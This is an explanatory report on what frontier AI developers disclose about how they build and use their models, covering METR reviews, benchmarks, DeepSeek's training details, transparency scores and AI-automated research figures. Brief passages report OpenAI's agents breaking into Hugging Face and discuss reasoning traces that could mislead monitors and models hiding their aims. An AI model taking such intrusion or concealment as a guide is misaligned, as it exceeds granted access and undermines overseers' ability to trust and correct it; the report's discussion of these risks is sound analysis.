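# What frontier AI developers report about their own systems and how they build them

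## What is a first-hand account, and who is able to give one?

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. These companies test their models before anyone else can, decide how to train them, and increasingly use them for the research that leads to the next model. Outsiders can observe little of this directly, so they depend on what the companies and their staff report. By early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had published far more of these reports than the others, so what the public knows about the inside of the industry is mostly about those two companies.

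Events at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in the autumn of 2026 illustrate how unevenly people share this knowledge. Anthropic was working with a model more capable than any it had released. The company held the full record of how it had trained the model and how the model scored on tests. Its researchers knew what working with the model was like. In informal polls on the company's chat system they rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive with it as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

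METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data. It saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 staff members, although Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

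A member of Congress can read only the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that passages had been removed and whether its findings depended on them. The legislator therefore learns that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that much of the evidence for this is missing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi urged Congress to subpoena the rest.

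A first-hand account is a statement about a model or its development by the company that built it, or by someone who works or worked there. METR's report is not a first-hand account, although METR drew its own conclusions from first-hand material that Anthropic chose to show it. METR takes no payment for such work, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models.

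The model in this case was an internal model, meaning one that the company uses but has not released. This is common. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary arguing for more government insight into such systems, points out that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all internal for months while their makers tested and refined them. More worryingly, it argues that once a model can do useful research, a company gains by keeping it from competitors, so the wait before release may grow. Agents do much of the work that developers give to internal models. An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor, rather than only to answer a question.

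### The kinds of account

Developers publish some accounts routinely. A system card accompanies a new model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. A risk report is a periodic argument about how much risk a developer's models pose, sometimes with a fuller private version. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report ran to 186 pages, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Companies also publish posts based on internal data, such as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), on how its researchers use agents. Other accounts are prompted by incidents or required by law. In August 2026, OpenAI reported on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, answered lawyers' questions under oath in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. US law required Anthropic to issue a prospectus when it sold shares to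 the public in November 2026.

The penalties in the table are those of US law, in outline.

| Account | Who speaks | Who checks it | Penalty for a false statement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The company | Its own staff; outside testers for some parts | Fine in California if materially false about catastrophic risk; otherwise loss of reputation | Claude Haiku 5.5 card, 2026 |
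| Risk report | The company | Internal reviewers; sometimes an outside reviewer such as METR | As for a system card | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Company post with internal data | The company or a research team | Usually nobody outside | Little, unless it misleads investors or customers | OpenAI on research acceleration, November 2026 |
| Incident report | The company | Those harmed; sometimes an outside investigator | As for a system card; possible lawsuits | OpenAI on Hugging Face, August 2026 |
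| Sworn testimony | A named person | Opposing lawyers or legislators, by questioning | Prison for perjury, if the falsehood is deliberate | Sutskever's deposition, October 2025 |
| Share prospectus | The company and its directors | Lawyers, auditors, banks; the securities regulator reviews disclosure | Investors can sue; prosecution if wilful | Anthropic's share sale, November 2026 |
| Employee statement | A current or former employee | Usually nobody | Little for an honest mistake | Sam McCandlish on METR's report, November 2026 |
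| Leak | Nobody, officially | Whoever receives it | Little for falsehood; the leaker risks dismissal or a lawsuit | Access to xAI's internal models, July 2025 |

The accounts that carry the heaviest penalties for false statements are the least likely to describe a model in detail. Witnesses answer the questions that lawyers ask, and Sutskever's deposition dealt mostly with OpenAI's leadership. A prospectus has to cover what matters to buyers of shares, which need not include how an unreleased model behaves. System cards and risk reports give much more technical detail, but the fine for a false statement in them is small relative to a frontier developer's revenue. The law that California passed in 2025 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation and excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Employees can lose their jobs for publishing a correct but confidential figure, but will probably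 suffer nothing for repeating a wrong one in good faith.

Outside checking varies just as much, even within one kind of document. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one, and asked the company more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) then reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the public text. Google and Meta appear here mainly through a joint pilot with Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot, which examined the agents that the four companies used internally. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models for the pilot, according to its *Progress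 Report* (2026).

Some accounts fit more than one row of the table. A post on METR's findings by McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, moves between "I" and "we". In the post, which is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions as a researcher and defended the redactions on the company's behalf. The leak in the table is unusual for a different reason. AI Frontiers recounts that a US government staffer accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Anybody who had used that access would have learnt what the models could do, without any explanation from xAI of what they were for.

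### What an account can be about

An account may contain claims about what a model can do, how the company made it, or how the company uses it, often side by side. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview made a small training program run about 52 times faster, which is a claim about ability, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, which is a claim about use. Claims about how a model was made are rarer, since they help competitors most. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI made one by publishing its internal measurements of pretraining, the first stage of training, including a figure for its next internal model.

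Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, can test the claims about ability. Anyone with access to a public model can run one and compare the result with the developer's. But a score measures only how well the finished model did, not how the developer built it. Two models may get the same score even if one developer used far more computing power and the other found a better training method, or if a person devised one model's training method and an AI model devised the other's. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. It could examine that explanation properly because Anthropic had shown it internal compute figures, which cannot be obtained by testing a released model.

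For a similar reason, outsiders cannot measure how a company uses its own models. That use depends on how many agents the researchers run, which tasks they hand over, how often they step in, and what the company is willing to spend. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at its public prices, and that a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. An outsider could not learn either number by testing the same model. Anthropic writes that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI speeds up AI development. A company that wants people to rely on its own data has an interest in saying this, but the argument does not depend on trusting the company.

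Public models can also give an outdated picture of ability. In its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that its models were improving at 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR's estimate was 1.9 times, and Infobae attributes the difference to METR's inclusion of newer, unreleased models. Zvi thinks someone looking only at the released models could still have argued that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

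Outsiders cannot rerun the measurements behind a developer's internal data, so both developers and readers of their accounts keep returning to two public measures.

### Two yardsticks

A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes the most widely used one, which its *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes as a single scale for comparing models over time. A statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the known scores, so it can compare two models even if they took partly different tests. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 in November 2026; OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra six days later. A score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores, and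 a single number can hide differences between skills. Epoch's Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, where Claude Fable 5.1 beat it with 167. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, revised the method to handle uncertainty in the scores better. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which includes its unreleased models and which outsiders cannot recompute. Both versions use tasks with checkable answers.

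A task time horizon expresses ability as a length of time. METR has people with relevant skills complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the chance that the model succeeds is roughly

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. Asking for 80% reliability gives a much shorter figure; with *b* = 1 it would be a quarter of *h*. METR put Claude Mythos Preview, a model of spring 2026, at "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what its tasks could then measure. Those are hours of human work. Anthropic's own paraphrase, that the model "could work for" that long, invites the common misreading that the horizon is the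 time for which a model can keep going.

METR's time horizon estimates are very uncertain. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12. Few tasks were hard enough to defeat the model, so METR could hardly set an upper limit. The figures for how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. A pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible systematic errors in these figures could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the time in which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. If that is right, the trend deserves more confidence than any single value on it. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more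 skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph* and argues that we learn almost nothing of substance from the measure, because the human sample is small and biased and the tasks are unrealistic. A computer scores the tasks, they involve no interaction with other agents, and mistakes have only minor consequences. METR acknowledges the tasks' limits, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

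Developers' internal data now allow a rough comparison between benchmark results and real work. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That would put their 50% time horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, at a few hours at most, far below METR's 16 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such figures from OpenAI and Google as proof that METR's benchmark badly overstates what models can do. The comparison is less direct than he suggests because the models, the tasks and the standard of success all differ. He could not include Anthropic, which had not released equally detailed data.

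## How do developers say a model is built?

Developers describe building a model in much the same order. They gather text and other data and pretrain a model on it. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards attempts that score well. They also train it to refuse dangerous requests and behave in a certain way, then test it and decide whether to release it. These stages overlap, since developers test models throughout training and often return to an earlier stage.

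DeepSeek gave one of the more detailed accounts of 2026. It released its V4 models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) explains how the company trained them, and comparing it with what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish makes it easier to see what those three leave out. DeepSeek's account is only a rough guide to how the other companies work. DeepSeek estimated that its best model trailed the frontier in reasoning by about three to six months.

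### Data and pretraining

In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more likely. DeepSeek reports that the larger of its two models, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. Each layer contains 384 small networks called experts, and a routing network picks six of them for each token.

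DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, starting with passages of about 4,000 tokens and lengthening them in steps to a million so that the model would learn to work with very long documents. It also published settings such as the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the model is. Finding good settings for a model of this size takes expensive experiments, so publishing them is useful to competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish these figures for their leading models. Their system cards usually list the kinds of data used, such as public web pages, licensed material and text written by other models, but not how much of each.

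Open-weight developers disclose less about data than about any other part of training. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay on the blog of the safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders note that these developers keep their data mixes secret, but doubt that this matters much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had no reason to exaggerate this gap. The report does mention a public consortium in Switzerland that released a model's weights, data and training code together, though that model does not compete at the frontier.

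### Reinforcement learning on prepared tasks

Developers prepare environments for reinforcement learning. An environment might consist of a copy of a software project with a bug, tools for working on the code, and a program that scores the result.

DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work. Each specialist learned from worked examples and then by trial and error, through a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt *i* gets a score rᵢ. In the method's original form, the training program then calculates

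Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group of attempts. A positive A makes the model more likely to act in that way again, and a negative A makes it less likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the scores are all equal and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that their current model can do only some of the time.

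A program can score code by running tests, but not an essay. DeepSeek had the model itself grade such work against written criteria, and trained it to do the tasks and grade them at the same time. The company reports that this gave robust scores with few human annotations. An independent check would be useful, because a grader may never penalize a weakness it shares with the model it grades.

DeepSeek then merged the specialists into one model through distillation. The merged model wrote its own answers, and the training program compared its probabilities for each token with those of a specialist, reducing

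KL(S ‖ T) = Σ S(x) log( S(x) / T(x) )

where S(x) and T(x) are the probabilities that the merged model and the specialist give to token *x*. The sum is large when the merged model favours tokens to which the specialist gives little probability. In the previous DeepSeek model, a final round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks had done this job.

Closed developers reveal much less about their tasks and scoring methods. Buck and Anders would especially like to know how the companies train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. If training on the final answer also changes how a model writes its working, that working could mislead people who read it to monitor the model.

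In September 2026, OpenAI gave some indication of the scale of this stage when it reported how it had reallocated computing power after restricting work on its GPT-6 Astra model for security reasons. In the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount for other models rose by 17.2%, an increase equal to about 85% of what Astra-class models lost. These figures imply that the other models began that week with roughly three times as much computing power as Astra-class models, whose allocation had already fallen in July. Readers cannot work out from these percentages how many chips either group had.

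### Safety and character training

Developers tell the public more about the behaviour they want from their models than about how they produce it. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are long public documents on how the companies' models should behave. Buck and Anders say very little is publicly known about how frontier developers do character training, which gives a model a stable manner and set of values. They think the most important information outsiders lack is what employees know about safety training and the problems that come up in it.

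The stages of training can work against each other. A developer might train a model to be honest and then, in reinforcement learning, reward it for passing tests by any means. Whether the model stays honest could depend on how the developer combines the two stages. Buck and Anders think such details matter for judging whether a model might hide its aims from its developer. But their evidence on how much outsiders are missing is mixed. Some employees told them inside information had moderately changed their views on this risk, while others said it had made little difference.

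DeepSeek's V4 report has long sections on architecture, hardware and post-training, but none on safety training or on tests for dangerous abilities.

### Testing and the decision to release

Closed developers disclose much more about testing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what 13 companies disclose about their main models and found that most publish a wide range of evaluations. But outsiders often cannot repeat the tests because the companies leave out the code and prompts. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. This makes the published results less informative, because a model may score well on a question it has already seen in training.

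Testing starts before training ends. OpenAI says its research includes catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Some tests also affect how a model is handled before its release is considered. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. When early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI moved work on the model into more secure research environments.

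OpenAI discloses little about how it decides to release a system. It writes that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, but it does not name them or explain how they weigh a commercial deadline against a worrying test. It can also choose to release a system only to some users. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported that in November OpenAI restricted a cybersecurity model to vetted users.

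### How an improvement gets into a model

OpenAI describes its research as a loop. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, look for bugs and misbehaviour, and add the ideas that work to a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest.

Epoch AI, which is outside the companies, describes the same work in more detail in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The paper divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. It is based on O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks but whose entries for computer scientists are too vague to use here. Epoch AI's researchers compiled more than sixty tasks from published work and their own brainstorming, and rated how far AI could already do each one. The "run" phase, for example, covers watching training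 runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service to customers stable. The researchers considered sorting the tasks by training stage instead, but tasks such as writing code for experiments would have appeared under every stage. OpenAI has since used the six phases to classify what its researchers ask agents to do.

DeepSeek's account of a fault in its training shows one improvement going through all six, although DeepSeek does not use Epoch AI's terms. While the company was training V4, the model's prediction error kept jumping. Engineers could go back to a copy of the model saved before a jump, but the jumps returned, so DeepSeek had to *decide* whether to live with them or look for a cause. It found that the jumps always came with extreme values in the layers that contain the experts, and that the routing network seemed to make these values worse.

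The design was to let the routing network lag slightly behind the rest of the model. At each training step, the model would process text with its current parameters but choose its experts with slightly older ones. A simple implementation would have required loading two copies of a very large model, so the engineers built a system that fetched the data for each step early, chose the experts then, and stored those choices until they were needed. This still made training about 20% slower.

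To avoid constant overhead, DeepSeek *ran* the method only when necessary. When a monitor detected a jump, it returned the model to a slightly earlier state and temporarily switched the lagging on. DeepSeek *analysed* the results and concluded that the method prevented the jumps with almost no overall overhead and without harming performance. The company acknowledges that it does not fully understand why the method works. It also capped extreme values directly, and does not report how much each remedy contributed. Finally, DeepSeek *communicated* the method by publishing it. At a closed developer, this last phase might well end with an internal memo, and OpenAI's account of its research loop does not follow any single improvement in this way.

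### What open-weight developers state and closed ones do not

OpenAI used to publish details of how it built its models. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and the make-up of its training data. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as the reasons. Other leading developers also became more guarded, and reports on closed models now give much less detail than those on open-weight models.

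| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Leading OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active per token | Not published |
| Layers | 61 | Not published |
| Pretraining data | 33 trillion tokens | Amount not published |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0002 | Not published |
| Largest batch | 94.4 million tokens | Not published |
| Reinforcement learning | Named algorithm, specialists merged by distillation | Described in general terms |
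| Training compute | Outsiders can calculate it roughly | Outsiders must estimate it from indirect evidence |
| Finished model | Free to download | Available only as a service |

Outsiders cannot always rebuild a model that has been openly released. *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (Help Net Security, 2026), a summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, noted that developers released most models without their training code. With the weights alone, researchers can run tests that a closed developer would not permit, but they cannot find out which data or training step caused a result.

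### The Transparency Index

The study by Wan and colleagues is the third edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. It came out in December 2025, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated it as the current edition in October 2026.

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and release; and 36 concern its use and effects. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then correct or add to its entry, which raised scores by an average of almost ten points. Seven companies supplied their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic,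 the team gathered the information itself, with help from an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave developers an average score of 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Anthropic scored 46 and DeepSeek 32, with Google and OpenAI between them. Alibaba scored 26, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

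DeepSeek publishes a lot about how it trains its models but scored lower than Anthropic, because the total combines very different kinds of openness. On the 34 indicators about resources, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI earned three points at most, and the French developer Mistral earned none. Google and OpenAI earned nothing for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Anthropic must therefore have earned nearly all of its points for testing, release, policies and use. The scores for each part are more useful than the total to somebody who wants to know how a company builds its models.

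The average score fell from 58 in 2024, but the two years are hard to compare because the team replaced 55 of the indicators and made others stricter, and fewer companies cooperated. Some disclosures did disappear. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stated its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, to about half its previous level. The scores also describe models that were current in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The index has not yet scored the disclosures for Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which by November 2026 led the rankings that PYMNTS reported.

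### Estimating training compute from outside

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model. It is one of the best clues to how much a company invested in a model and how much of an improvement came from better methods. If a developer states the size of the model and of its data, a simple approximation gives the compute for pretraining:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

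Here N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of tokens. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. For V4-Pro this gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. For the smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, it gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴. These figures leave out reinforcement learning, failed runs, experiments and the extra work of handling very long passages, so developing the models took more computation than this.

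Closed developers publish neither N nor D, so analysts have to start from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes how the organisation uses satellite images and permits to track the computing capacity and power use of large data centres. This can show roughly how many chips a site holds, but not how many of them worked on one model, since the same site may also run experiments and serve customers. If a training run used between a quarter and all of a site's chips, lasted between two and four months, and achieved between 25% and 50% of the chips' peak speed, the highest estimate of the computation used would be 16 times the lowest. These ranges are illustrative but not extreme. A reliable statement from the company about how long the run lasted would halve that ratio.

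Analysts can also estimate a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they know, although better training methods can raise scores too.

### Reasons for secrecy, and the reply

OpenAI's stated reasons for withholding details have changed little since GPT-4. In September 2026 it promised to keep reporting its progress while "balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information". A detailed account of training could help a competitor catch up without paying for the same experiments, and some details could help people remove a model's safeguards. Copyright gives developers another reason to say little about their data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

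Buck and Anders doubt that the technical secrets are worth much. They argue that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. They concede that this comparison flatters the open developers, who probably trained their models partly on the output of closed ones. They also say that companies did keep some methods secret for a time. For example, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew how best to balance a model's size against its amount of training data before Google's DeepMind published the rule. They guess that working inside a frontier developer is worth about as much as seeing two and a half months into the future. If that is right, companies would lose little by publishing more about their algorithms, but outsiders would not gain much either. The argument for disclosure is stronger for safety training, where they think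 outsiders are missing more.

Others reply that companies choose to be secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences in disclosure between companies mainly to how much each one cares about transparency, rather than to industry-wide pressures. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose almost everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM sells to other businesses and does not compete for the most capable model, so its training methods are worth less to a rival than OpenAI's.

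Some items in the index cover how much companies pay the people who write their training data, where those people live, and how much water a training run consumes. It is hard to see how a competitor could use this information to build a better model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most three points out of 34, so they must have left most items like these unanswered too, and neither security nor competition explains that very well.

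## How much of their own research do developers hand to their models?

Research has no natural unit, so developers count what their computer systems already record, such as lines of code, the hours agents run, and the cost of running them. Anthropic has also tried to rate the research tasks themselves. Nearly all the published figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and most could rise without the models doing any more research.

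### Code

*When AI builds itself* reports that more than 80% of the lines of code Anthropic's staff merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026 could be attributed to Claude. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code.

Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated a higher share, 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code, much of which nobody would merge. The lower, measured figure is also conservative, because the company's attribution tool misses some of Claude's lines and the lines not credited to Claude include files that ordinary programs generate automatically. The Next Web used the measured figure in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's headline gave "over 90".

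Google has given a figure of 75% for AI's part in its new code, slightly lower than Anthropic's. The two figures can't be used to compare how much AI research each company hands to its models, because Google's engineers also write code for search, advertising and phones, and companies can define both "new code" and AI's part in it in several ways.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The introduction to the same post instead compares the present with 2021–2025. Output was already climbing in 2025, so the two comparisons should not give the same number. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

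The two figures seem inconsistent. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times as much as the engineer merged in 2024, when people wrote almost everything. Engineers presumably aren't typing more than they did then, and one Anthropic employee said they had written no code for about five months. More likely, much of the 20% is generated files and lines by Claude that the attribution tool missed. If so, the leaders' estimate may be closer to the truth.

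The share of lines that Claude writes does not measure the work done before the code is written. An engineer may spend a day finding out which ten lines to change, and Claude may then write them in a minute. Some of the extra code would also never have existed without Claude. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned anyone to the work for that long, so the fixes did not save four years of anyone's time.

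More code also means more to check, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. Claude writes most of the code, and an automated Claude reviewer now does part of the checking by reading proposed changes before they merge. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Staff do not fully agree on how good Claude's code is, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

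### Running time and spending

In the September 2026 edition of *Research acceleration*, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, remarked that the number may sound like three additional researchers for every human one.

It means something else. Take 100 researchers who each work an eight-hour day, which makes 800 hours of human labour. The agents then run for

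3.1 × 800 = 2,480 hours

or 310 agent-workdays. But an agent can run all night. One that never stops accumulates 24 hours a day, which OpenAI's method would count as three workdays. About 103 agents running around the clock would therefore be enough to produce the figure, or roughly one for each researcher.

The ratio measures how long agents run, regardless of what they produce. If the 100 researchers threw away half of their agents' output, the ratio would still be 3.1. If OpenAI gave them a model that did the same work in half the time, and they assigned no extra work, the ratio would fall to 1.55 even though the agents were doing just as much.

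Spending has similar problems as a measure of delegation. The median researcher made only modest use of agents at the start of the year, but by mid-August used more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. Some of this growth surely reflects more delegation. But a researcher who switches to a more expensive model, or sets four agents to work on the same problem and keeps the best answer, spends more without delegating any more work. OpenAI also counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) observed that working with agents took off at OpenAI in 2026 much as it did everywhere else, so heavy use alone does not show that agents are doing research.

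OpenAI shows what the agents do in more detail by sorting their output into Epoch AI's six phases of AI research. Output grew in every category between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was already the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs grew notably. High-level planning remained a minimal share, which fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. However, the amount of text an agent writes is a poor measure of planning, because a one-sentence decision to abandon a project can change what hundreds of agents do for the next month.

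OpenAI also noticed that its researchers were asking each other for less help. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they rose to make up for it. This evidence is indirect, but nobody set up the office hours to measure AI, and researchers had no reason to stay away unless they were getting answers somewhere else.

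OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. They had far more computing power by then, so the company does not credit the agents with the whole increase.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic tried to measure directly how much of its research Claude was doing. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's research and development tasks on a scale that Epoch AI devised. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement.

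Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains the two levels just below full autonomy. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AL5 would require AI to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

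Suppose a researcher wants to know whether filtering the training data differently would improve a model. At AL3, the researcher might specify the experiment, have Claude write the code, check the code, and tell Claude what to run next. At AL4, the researcher would ask Claude to find out whether the filter helps, and look over its plan and results. At AL5, Claude would notice the problem with the data, build the filter, and put it into the next training run without being asked.

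Anthropic found that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, including the 26% that Claude led, so at least 64% was at AL3. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

"Leads" is a strange name for AL4, because a person still chooses the task and supervises it, which in ordinary English would make the person the leader. Press reports made the claim sound even stronger. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that Claude also collaborated with staff on about 90% of their work, which could suggest that the 26% was in addition to that 90%.

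The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved, because the index has a threshold. If Claude was nearly good enough to do many tasks at AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all over the threshold by August. Claude could also become much better at tasks that remain at AL3 without changing its share at AL4.

Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages and other documents, and had its own models rate the work. These records leave out whatever staff don't write down. If a researcher thinks through an idea on a walk and then asks Claude to test it, the records may show a short prompt followed by a lot of work by Claude. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that developers lack a standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated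 work is risky.

If the rater wrongly moved one in ten AL3 tasks up to AL4, that alone would add about seven percentage points to Claude's share. But a rater that regularly made this mistake would probably have put more than 1% of the work at AL4 in February too, unless there was little AL3 work to move up. The trend is therefore probably more reliable than the exact level. The percentage also depends on how the work is divided. If a project consists of one difficult decision and nine routine jobs, Claude could lead 90% of it without contributing to the decision.

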